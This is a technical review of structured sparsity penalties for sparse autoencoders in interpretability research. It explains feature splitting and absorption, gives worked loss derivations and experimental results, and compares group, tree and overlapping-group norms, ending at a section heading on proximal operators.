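# Structured sparsity penalties and feature splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

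## Sparse dictionaries, their two common failures, and the idea of structured penalties

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. A sparsity penalty in the training objective keeps the sums short by penalizing active directions. The usual penalties apply to each direction separately, while structured sparsity penalties apply to sets of directions, which can be groups, branches of a tree, or overlapping sets. Researchers are interested in structured penalties because ordinary SAEs have two recurring defects, feature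 splitting and feature absorption.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word) or one image patch. In many layers each entry is the output of one neuron, but interpreting the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and its value alone isn't enough to tell which of the four is present.

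The linear representation hypothesis proposes directions in activation space as the better unit. From here on, a feature means a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses the hypothesis by writing an activation as the sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its fixed direction. Linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes a model's output in the expected way. There are also counterexamples, such as features that seem to occupy several dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

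The superposition hypothesis explains why the directions do not line up with neurons. It holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, which is called interference. Interference matters less when features are sparse, that is, each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five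 as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that also shows what is needed to recover the features. Let two features each be present with probability $p$, and store both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the two become. A tool for recovering features from superposition therefore needs some nonlinearity and depends on the features being sparse.

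Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also occur without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. The success of SAEs does not prove superposition either, because dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is none.

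### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

Suppose the two hypotheses hold well enough. Reading an activation then means finding the unknown directions and, for each input, the few that are in use. An SAE learns to do both. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation $x$ it receives:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

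The first equation is the encoder, which computes one score for each hidden unit and uses ReLU to set negative scores to zero. The second is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its unit's value, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each hidden unit is called a latent, its decoder column is an atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The vector $z$ is the input's code, and the set of latents with nonzero values is the code's support. This report distinguishes "latent" from "feature" because a given latent may not capture a feature of the model.

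Training minimises a loss with two terms. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, give the standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. The atoms have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, training could shrink every value in $z$ and lengthen the atoms to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

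Three norms recur in this literature. For the code $z = (3, 0, 4)$, the $\ell_0$ norm counts the nonzero entries and gives 2, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values and gives 7, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, 5. The $\ell_0$ norm is not strictly a norm, since doubling the code leaves it unchanged. A code is sparse in the everyday sense when its $\ell_0$ is small, and papers report this as L0, the average number of active latents per input. But $\ell_0$ changes only in whole-number jumps and has no slope for gradient-based training to follow, so training uses the $\ell_1$ norm instead.

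An $\ell_1$ penalty produces exact zeros because of its geometry. The set of codes with $\ell_1$ norm at most 1 is a diamond, or its higher-dimensional analogue, with corners and edges where some entries are exactly zero, and the best compromise with the reconstruction term tends to lie there. The corresponding set for the $\ell_2$ norm is a ball, which is the same in every direction, so an $\ell_2$ penalty on the whole code shrinks entries without removing them. Structured penalties instead apply the $\ell_2$ norm within groups of latents. The $\ell_1$ norm also biases the values of active latents downward, because it penalizes the size of a value as well as its presence.

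TopK SAEs replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so no input has more than $k$ active latents. There is no $\lambda$ to tune, and the remaining values do not shrink. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for $k$. The weakness is that every input has the same limit, whether it is a comma or a token in the middle of a dense technical argument. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this limit by keeping the $Bk$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ inputs, so individual inputs can use more or fewer than $k$ latents while the average stays at $k$. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so an input's code no longer depends on the other inputs.

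None of these rules takes account of which latents are active together. The $\ell_1$ penalty adds a separate term for each latent, and TopK and BatchTopK count each active latent once toward the budget.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary represents one concept with several narrower latents and has no latent for the whole concept. For example, a small dictionary may contain a latent that fires on mathematical text, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate latents that fire on algebra and on geometry but none that fires on mathematical text in general.

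Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for a pattern they observed as they widened their dictionaries. They trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of latents specific to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, rose from one at 512 latents to three at 4,096 and many more at 16,384. They did not regard this as a defect. Of the three latents, one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one responded to strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. They conjectured that a small dictionary summarizes the model's features and a large one shows them in more detail. Later usage is more negative, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE with parent and child latents, uses the term only when a dictionary contains the fragments of a general concept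 but not the concept itself.

The problems come from feature splitting in this stricter sense. Someone who finds the algebra latent, sees it fire on equations and labels it "mathematics" will miss text about geometry. If they switch the latent off to test what the model does without the concept, the rest of the concept stays in place. The experimenter also chooses the dictionary's width, so the number of mathematical latents is weak evidence of how many mathematical features the model has.

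Feature absorption is harder to notice because a general latent exists and looks right, but does not fire on some of its cases, where a more specific latent carries its direction instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and examined one instance closely in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. In a published SAE for one of the model's early layers, a latent fires on tokens that begin with the letter S. It detects that property with an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and 1 is perfect. It does not fire on the token "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

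A linear probe, a simple classifier that Chanin and colleagues trained on labelled activations, can still detect "starts with S" in the model's activation for "short". The atom of the "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the general latent's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Zeroing the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. The damage disappeared when the team removed the probe's direction from the atom before zeroing the latent. The model was therefore using first-letter information from a latent whose label mentions only the word "short".

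The usual way of checking a latent cannot reveal absorption. An analyst looks at the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly, and for the S latent all of them begin with S. The errors are among the inputs on which it does not fire, which the analyst never sees. These gaps matter little for spelling, but if someone uses a latent to detect deceptive or biased behaviour, they could fall on the cases that matter, and the latent's top examples would not reveal them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the width or the sparsity did not remove it. Penalizing each active latent encourages both failures, since one specific latent incurs a smaller penalty than a specific and a general latent together. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a penalty that spans several inputs, proves this for the $\ell_1$ penalty and for TopK.

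### What "faithful" means

Low reconstruction error at a low L0 is weak evidence that an SAE is good. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by keeping one atom for each activation, and it would explain nothing. We therefore need a stricter standard, and call a dictionary faithful to the extent that its latents correspond to features the model has, fire wherever those features are present, and recur across training runs.

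Correspondence is the hardest of these to establish, because no one has a list of a language model's features to compare against. Indirect scores can be misleadingly high. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Splitting puts correspondence in doubt, since the fragments may reflect either distinctions present in the model or only the dictionary's extra capacity. Absorption breaks the condition that a latent fires wherever its feature is present.

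Recurrence is easier to test, though the results vary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when only the random seed changes, and that frequent and clear latents are the most stable. Shi and colleagues report that, for two dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine of at least 0.7. They conclude that agreement depends on the training objective, how the runs begin, and whether one compares single directions or the subspaces they span. Recurrence doesn't prove the other two properties, because every run may learn the same gap at "short" if the loss rewards that gap.

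### Charging for latents together

Structured sparsity is older than SAEs and comes from statistics and signal processing. Both fields use the $\ell_1$ norm to pick a few relevant variables out of many, a method called the lasso in statistics and basis pursuit in signal processing. In a review of the field, *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011) observe that the $\ell_1$ norm selects each variable individually and ignores any relation among them, even a known one. In brain imaging, for example, the points that distinguish two mental states should form small connected regions. In tumour diagnosis from genomic profiles, the relevant measurements should lie in unbroken stretches of the genome. The group lasso uses such knowledge by penalising whole groups of variables, so that the members of a group enter or leave the solution together. In *Structured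 Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009) let the groups overlap, which widens the range of patterns a penalty can favour. One choice of overlapping groups enforces a hierarchy, in which a variable may be active only if all its ancestors in a tree are active.

The hierarchical rule seems well suited to preventing absorption. If the "short" latent could fire only alongside the "starts with S" latent, the autoencoder could not silence the general latent when the "short" latent fires. Chanin and colleagues named the group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding as promising directions for future work, and others have since tried penalties of this kind. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), for instance, groups the patches of an image by visual region. One of its penalties encourages patches in the same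 region to share a small set of latents, and another discourages a latent from firing in several regions.

Transferring these penalties from statistics to SAEs is not straightforward. A geneticist knows which measurements are neighbours before the analysis begins, but an SAE's latents have no meaning until training, so no one can say in advance which of them belong to mathematics or which should be the parent of "short". The groups must instead come from an arbitrary assignment, a tree of fixed shape that training fills in, or some structure in the data. A penalty can also guarantee that two latents fire together without guaranteeing that either one corresponds to a feature of the model. It is therefore an open question, in both theory and experiment, whether choosing which latents to penalize together removes splitting and absorption or only changes their form.

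## Why charging for each latent separately rewards splitting and absorption

A penalty on single latents leads to splitting and absorption for two reasons. First, some features occur only together with a more general feature, and one latent that combines the two incurs a smaller penalty than a pair of latents. Second, some features seem to occupy a plane or a larger subspace, and many narrow latents can describe such a feature at a lower penalty than a few broad ones. A structured penalty that ties child latents to parents addresses the first cause, and one that switches whole blocks of latents on and off addresses the second.

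### A child latent that carries its parent's direction

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions of length one, $p$ and $c$, and the child never occurs without the parent, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs the activation $p + c$ by firing both latents at strength 1, so the $\ell_1$ penalty is 2. If the child's atom points along $p + c$ instead, the child latent can reconstruct the activation alone. It must fire at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ because atoms have length one. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. This is the lowest penalty possible for an exact reconstruction, because the length of a weighted sum of unit atoms never exceeds the sum of the weights, and $p + c$ has length 1.41.

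TopK has no $\ell_1$ penalty, but the merged atom lets the activation $p + c$ use one of the $k$ slots instead of two. The free slot can then go to another feature that the reconstruction would otherwise leave out.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily along a path from separate latents to full absorption. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent latent's encoder reads the direction $p - \delta c$, and its atom is $p$. The child latent's encoder reads $c$, and its atom is $c + \delta p$. Three kinds of input are possible:

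| Input | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction | $\ell_1$ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $1$ | $0$ | $p$ | $1$ |
| $p + c$ | $1 - \delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$ | $2 - \delta$ |
| neither | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

If the parent and child occur together with probability $q$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $r$, the expected sparsity penalty is $q(2 - \delta) + r$. The penalty falls at rate $q$ as $\delta$ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. At $\delta = 1$, the parent latent's encoder direction is $p - c$, so its activation on $p + c$ is exactly zero. The S latent fails to activate on "short" in the same way.

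In the proof, the child's atom can grow longer than unit length, which the standard SAE loss does not allow, so the proof overstates the reduction in the penalty. Rescaling the atom to unit length gives a penalty of $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ on $p + c$. This still falls steadily as $\delta$ increases, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

The result depends on the child never occurring alone, because an atom along $p + c$ cannot represent $c$ by itself. Chanin and colleagues checked this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. They then made one feature (the child) occur only when another (the parent) was present. The SAE merged the two directions in the child's atom, the parent latent stopped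 firing when the child was present, and the two unrelated features kept their clean latents. A BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve features showed the same pattern with no $\ell_1$ term in its loss.

When the data are less tidy, absorption weakens but doesn't disappear, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both. Varying the parent's strength had a similar effect. A merged atom fixes the ratio of parent to child, so the parent latent must make up any difference. It fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Someone who reads the parent latent's value as the strength of the parent feature would therefore underestimate that strength whenever the child is present.

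### When a parent atom replaces its children

So far the reconstruction has been perfect. With a high enough penalty, a dictionary can lower its loss by accepting some error, and then a general atom can displace the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate where this happens for a family of related features, such as fruit with its members apple, banana and pear. The family shares a direction $v$ of length one. Child $i$ has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. If $k$ children are active, the activation is

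$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i .$$

The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. Using one latent per active child leaves no error and costs $\lambda k$. Using only the parent atom loses all the differences between the children, an error of $\alpha^2 k$, and costs $\lambda$ for the single latent. The parent atom alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

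For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and four active children, the boundary is 0.33. At a penalty of 0.4, the four child latents add 1.6 to the loss, and the parent atom adds 1.4. The boundary is 0.5 for two active children and approaches 0.25 as the number grows. With one active child there is no boundary, because the parent atom doesn't reduce the penalty and adds an error. That may be the usual case for a token that names a single fruit.

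Zhang and colleagues call this outcome "parent absorption", which is easily misread. They mean that the parent atom replaces the children. In Chanin and colleagues' usage, the child latent takes over the parent's direction and the parent latent falls silent, which is the reverse. *HiPACE* separates three notions that the literature calls absorption:

- Structural absorption concerns the dictionary, and asks whether it holds a parent atom in place of the children's.
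- Per-sample firing concerns one input, and asks whether a child latent fires when its feature is present.
- Subset skipping concerns a latent's whole record, and asks whether it fires on all members of its concept or misses some of them. This is Chanin and colleagues' notion.

The formula for $\lambda_c$ predicts only structural absorption, so evidence for it says little about silent parent latents.

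The evidence for the formula is also mixed. It matched the crossover to within about 5% in all 30 synthetic settings, but that check only calculated the loss for each of the two strategies, without training an SAE. In 12 of 16 settings with trained TopK SAEs, the crossover came within one step of the predicted budget. Zhang and colleagues also preregistered a test on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. To pass, the correlation between the estimated boundary and their measure of absorption had to be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. They traced the failure to differences in family size and developed another measure, which compares how well the parent's and the children's directions match atoms in the dictionary. On held-out families, this measure gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers after controlling for family size. But with size fixed, the estimated boundary varies mostly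 with $\alpha^2$, so the result may show mainly that families with similar members have a strong shared direction, which could hold under any sparsity rule.

### Features with more than one dimension

Hierarchy does not explain every case of splitting. In the open language model Mistral-7B, the activations for month names form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which months the model predicts. A ring needs two dimensions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) ask how many atoms an SAE needs to represent such a feature, and whether its loss favours using more.

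Suppose a feature occupies a subspace of dimension $d$, its activations have length $t$, and the SAE may use at most $k$ atoms at a time to describe it. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ perpendicular atoms reconstruct every value exactly. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of atoms $N$ needed to come within an error $\varepsilon$ of every value satisfies

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

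where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The simplest case is a circle with one active atom, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$. Each atom defines a line through the centre and covers only the points of the circle close to that line. An error of 10% of the radius takes 16 lines, and an error of 1% takes 158. In four dimensions, a tenfold cut in the error multiplies the bound by 1,000 with one active atom, by 10 with two and by about 2 with three. With four active atoms, four atoms in total are enough for any error.

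The proof compares areas on a sphere. Any $k$ atoms span a subspace, and the activations within $\varepsilon$ of it form a band whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ atoms offers at most $kN^k$ choices of up to $k$ atoms, and their bands must together cover the feature's values. So $N^k$ must be at least proportional to $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound on $N$.

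The argument requires the feature's values to fill at least a small patch of the sphere. If the seven days of the week sat at seven fixed points, they would need no more than seven atoms, however small the error. The argument also requires $k$ to be below $d$, which is more restrictive. TopK SAEs commonly allow 32 to 150 active latents, far more than the two dimensions of a ring, so the bound applies only if other features in the same activation use nearly all of those latents.

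Dalili and Mahdavi produced that shortage by training TopK SAEs on synthetic data that mixed 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions, four at a time. With 64 active latents, a 16-dimensional feature was spread over about 32 atoms on average. With 32 active latents, the number rose to 647, and the share of the feature's variance that the SAE explained fell from 93% to 47%. Four-dimensional features stayed at about eight atoms under both limits. The bound would suggest this difference between large and small features.

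An $\ell_1$ penalty favours extra atoms even when there is no shortage. Dalili and Mahdavi start with a dictionary of $d$ perpendicular atoms that span the feature, spread the inputs evenly over the sphere of radius $t$, and choose for each input the code that minimises half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the $\ell_1$ norm. The argument then has three steps:

1. The best code shortens each coordinate by $\lambda$, because the last part of a coordinate adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. This leaves an error of size $\lambda$ along every atom.
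2. On inputs whose coordinates are all positive and larger than $\lambda$, these errors add up to a vector along the diagonal, with length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$.
3. A new atom along the diagonal reduces the error term at a rate of $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ per unit of strength, while the penalty rises at a rate of only $\lambda$. Firing it slightly therefore lowers the loss.

The same holds for every other unit direction in the subspace that does not lie along one of the original atoms. If $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the new direction's coordinates, here written $c$, the average loss falls by at least

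$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\left(\|c\|_1 - 1\right)^2 \Pr(\text{inputs in the affected region}),$$

provided that $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt{d}$. The gain is small. For the diagonal of a plane it is at least $0.086\,\lambda^2$ on the affected inputs. But it is always positive, although the new atom adds nothing that the dictionary could not already represent. A related result covers dictionaries of fixed width: if some atoms merely duplicate others, a slight rotation of a duplicate lowers the loss. Spare latents therefore tend to become fragments.

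The penalty falls for the same reason as in the parent-and-child case. An activation halfway between two perpendicular atoms has a lower penalty when it has its own atom, and the loss on any activation is lowest when an atom points in its direction. In the limit, this leads to the dictionary with one atom per activation that Karvonen and colleagues warned about.

The $\ell_1$ theorem assumes a single feature and codes optimised separately for each input, whereas a real encoder must produce its codes in one pass. The theorem also does not cover TopK, which does not shrink activations. For a TopK SAE with enough active latents for every feature, neither the covering bound nor the $\ell_1$ theorem predicts splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is to make a block of latents, instead of a single latent, the unit of sparsity.

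It is also uncertain how many features really have several dimensions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that rings and curves can arise from ordinary one-dimensional features that tend to be active together, even if their directions are unrelated. They recovered such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of SAE latents. If they are right, several latents for the months could describe the model correctly instead of fragmenting a single feature.

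### Penalties that treat each input separately

Standard penalties ignore relations between inputs as well as relations between latents. The loss of an SAE on an image is a sum over its patches, so shuffling the patches and their codes together leaves it unchanged. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* and point out that, given equal reconstruction and sparsity, a latent that covers a whole staircase therefore scores no better than one that covers scattered pieces of it. In probabilistic terms, the penalty is equivalent to assuming that neighbouring patches contain unrelated concepts. This assumption does not hold for the activations of the vision model DINOv2, where a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

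The proof shows that fragmenting a map leaves the loss unchanged, which is weaker than showing that the loss rewards fragmentation. Mencattini and colleagues' Spatial-SAE gives more direct evidence by changing the loss. It divides each code into a smooth part, which a penalty pushes to agree between neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On synthetic images with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in every matched comparison for TopK and BatchTopK, and in 86% of comparisons for ReLU SAEs. On DINOv2 with TopK, the score of the best latent for each object class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score.

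Reconstruction became worse, mostly in fine detail. The standard SAE's explained variance was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly. Some of the lost detail may be noise for someone looking for objects, but it was still part of the activations.

### Whether a different width or sparsity helps

Chanin and colleagues tested whether splitting and absorption come only from a badly chosen width or penalty, in which case tuning would be simpler than designing a new penalty. They used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at many levels of sparsity. Absorption was more common in the wider dictionaries and in the sparser ones. Splitting also increased with sparsity. For example, one dictionary had separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase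 "l" and with a capital "L".

At a low L0, the latents for first letters were usually right when they fired but missed many words that begin with their letter. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) made them catch more of these words but also fire on words that begin with other letters. On average, results were best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. No SAE matched a linear probe.

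These trends do not hold everywhere. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small and scored them on the same first-letter task with a somewhat different measure of absorption. In a BatchTopK SAE with 24,576 latents, average absorption rose from 9% at an L0 of 60 to 25% at 120 and 32% at 240, the opposite of the trend in Gemma Scope. A stricter score, which counts only cases where the main latents are inactive, also rose, from 15% to 28%. In their TopK SAEs, width had no consistent effect on average absorption. With 12,288, 24,576 and 49,152 latents, it was 11%, 12% and 12% at an L0 of 60, but 14%, 22% and 13% at an L0 of 120. The stricter score did rise with width at an L0 of 60, from 17% to 22% to 26%. The two studies used different models, training methods and measures, so it is unclear which difference reverses the sparsity trend.

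Peng and colleagues give a reason to expect much wider dictionaries to do better. Their theory assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features. They prove that a dictionary with low enough reconstruction error and the right limit on active latents recovers the features that are most common relative to those it has no room for. As the dictionary grows, it should recover more features, including both parents and children.

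As a dictionary gets wider, it can split a parent feature before it learns a separate latent for it. Take a parent feature "pet" with the children "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has room for only one latent, it learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With room for three, it can have a latent for each feature. Recovery of the parent should therefore fall and then rise as width increases, following a U shape.

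Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In one of them, Google's gemini-embedding-2, the feature "begins with a" followed the predicted course. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best latent for "a" fired:

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
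| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the atom for "ab" was a mixture of roughly 0.85 of the "ab" direction and 0.36 of the "a" direction, with both directions taken from the largest SAE's atoms. This is the merged atom in Chanin and colleagues' proof, and the "a" latent has gaps where the proof predicts them. At 131,072 latents, the SAE had separate atoms for "a" and "ab", and both latents fired on most words beginning with "ab". Across three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and biological species), average recovery at each level was best in one of the two largest SAEs.

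Peng and colleagues also raised the limit on active latents as width increased, from 32 in the four smallest SAEs to 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest. When they set the limit to 128 for the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared, so the parent had vanished at medium width mainly because too few latents could be active. This may also help explain the Gemma Scope result. A wider dictionary can represent more of the features present in an input, so an L0 that suits a narrow dictionary may be too low for a wide one.

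The theorem on hierarchies seems to conflict with the proof that absorption always lowers the loss because the two rest on different assumptions. Peng and colleagues minimise reconstruction error under a sparsity limit that leaves room for every feature in the input, so merging features into one atom has no advantage. They also let a child feature be stronger than its parent. Absorption requires the parent latent to subtract a share of the child's strength from its own value. If the child is much stronger than the parent, the result is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the reconstruction is wrong. This never happens in Chanin and colleagues' proof, where both strengths are always 1.

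The theorem shows that absorption can be avoided in principle, but applying it requires a limit on active latents that suits the data. Nobody knows how many features a language model's activation contains, and the number probably differs from token to token. Peng and colleagues leave language model activations for future work, and these may behave differently from embeddings of whole texts. Even for a single task, Chanin and colleagues found no setting that suited every concept. Latents for many letters were most accurate at an L0 of about 30 to 50, while those for rare letters such as "z" did best in the sparsest dictionaries.

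## Group, tree and overlapping-group norms: what each charges for and how it is computed

A structured penalty keeps the reconstruction error in the SAE loss and replaces the $\ell_1$ norm with a sum over sets of latents:

$$\Omega(z) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \omega_g \, \|z_g\|_2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a list of groups, $z_g$ is the part of the code that belongs to group $g$, and $\omega_g$ is a positive weight, equal to 1 below unless stated otherwise. If every latent forms its own group, the sum is the $\ell_1$ norm. If one group holds all the latents, the sum is the $\ell_2$ norm, which produces no exact zeros. For groupings between these two, the sum acts like an $\ell_1$ norm on the lengths of the groups, so it pushes whole groups to zero and leaves the latents inside an active group nonzero. The list of groups therefore determines which supports are possible.

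### Which supports each norm allows

The group lasso places each latent in exactly one group. With four latents in the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the codes $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 4, 0)$ both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 7, but the group norm is 5 for the first, which stays within one group, and 7 for the second, which spreads over two. Under this penalty, the support is a union of whole groups. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (2021) links this pattern to clustering, since the active group can indicate which cluster an input belongs to.

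The code is usually dense inside an active group. If latent 1 is 3, raising latent 2 from 0 to 0.1 adds less than 0.002 to the norm, so almost any improvement in reconstruction outweighs this increase. *C-HiLasso* (2010), a paper on sparse coding with groups, restores sparsity within the groups by adding an $\ell_1$ term to the group norm.

With overlapping groups, a latent is zero if any group containing it is zero. The zeros therefore form a union of groups, and the support is the remaining latents. Jenatton and colleagues proved that this holds with probability one for sufficiently sparse solutions of a regression problem with continuously distributed outcomes. For example, if five latents are arranged in a row and the groups are all the shorter stretches that begin at either end, zeroing one stretch from each end leaves an unbroken run in the middle. This norm therefore selects neighbouring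 latents together.

The tree norm has one group for each latent, consisting of that latent and all its descendants. Zeroing a group removes a whole branch, so a latent can be active only if all its ancestors are active. For a parent with value $z_P$ and one child with value $z_C$, the norm is

$$\Omega_{\text{tree}}(z) = \sqrt{z_P^2 + z_C^2} + |z_C| .$$

The child's value enters both terms, while the parent's enters only one. With the child at 4, raising the parent from 0 to 1 adds 0.12 to the tree norm, compared with 1 for the $\ell_1$ norm. The tree norm thus leads to the ancestor rule because activating an ancestor adds little to the penalty once its descendant is active. It does not explicitly forbid a child from being active without its parent.

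Some features have more than one parent. For example, "short" is a child of both "starts with S" and "adjective". *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (Yan and Bien, 2015) allows for this by replacing the tree with a directed acyclic graph. Each group still consists of a latent and its descendants, and a latent can still be active only if all its ancestors are. But the groups for "starts with S" and "adjective" now overlap without either containing the other, which makes the norm harder to compute.

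Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011), in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, wanted supports that are unions of overlapping groups, which the plain overlapping norm does not give. Suppose the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Zeroing {2, 3} removes latent 2 and leaves latent 1 alone, even though latents 1 and 2 form a group. Their latent group lasso divides the code into one piece $v^g$ per group and penalizes the pieces:

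$$\Omega_{\cup}(z) = \min \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \omega_g \, \|v^g\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} v^g = z ,$$

where each $v^g$ is zero outside its group. Dropping the piece for {2, 3} now leaves latents 1 and 2. For the code $(3, 4, 0)$, the plain norm is $5 + 4 = 9$, because latent 2 counts in both groups, and the latent group lasso gives 5. "Latent" in this name refers to the auxiliary pieces and has nothing to do with the hidden units of an SAE.

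The latent group lasso can also express a hierarchy if each group consists of a latent and its ancestors, so the groups for a parent P and its child C are {P} and {P, C}. Yan and Bien show that this construction and the tree norm are designed to produce the same supports but shrink the values differently.

*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), a survey of such norms, notes that group weights matter much more when groups overlap, because they affect which supports can occur. For example, if the parent-child groups {P} and {P, C} have equal weights, the piece for {P, C} can represent the parent alone with the same penalty, so {P} is redundant. The norm then reduces to the ordinary length $\sqrt{z_P^2 + z_C^2}$, which does not push the child to zero while the parent stays active. To keep the hierarchy, {P, C} needs a larger weight than {P}, such as $\sqrt{2}$ against 1.

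### Proximal operators

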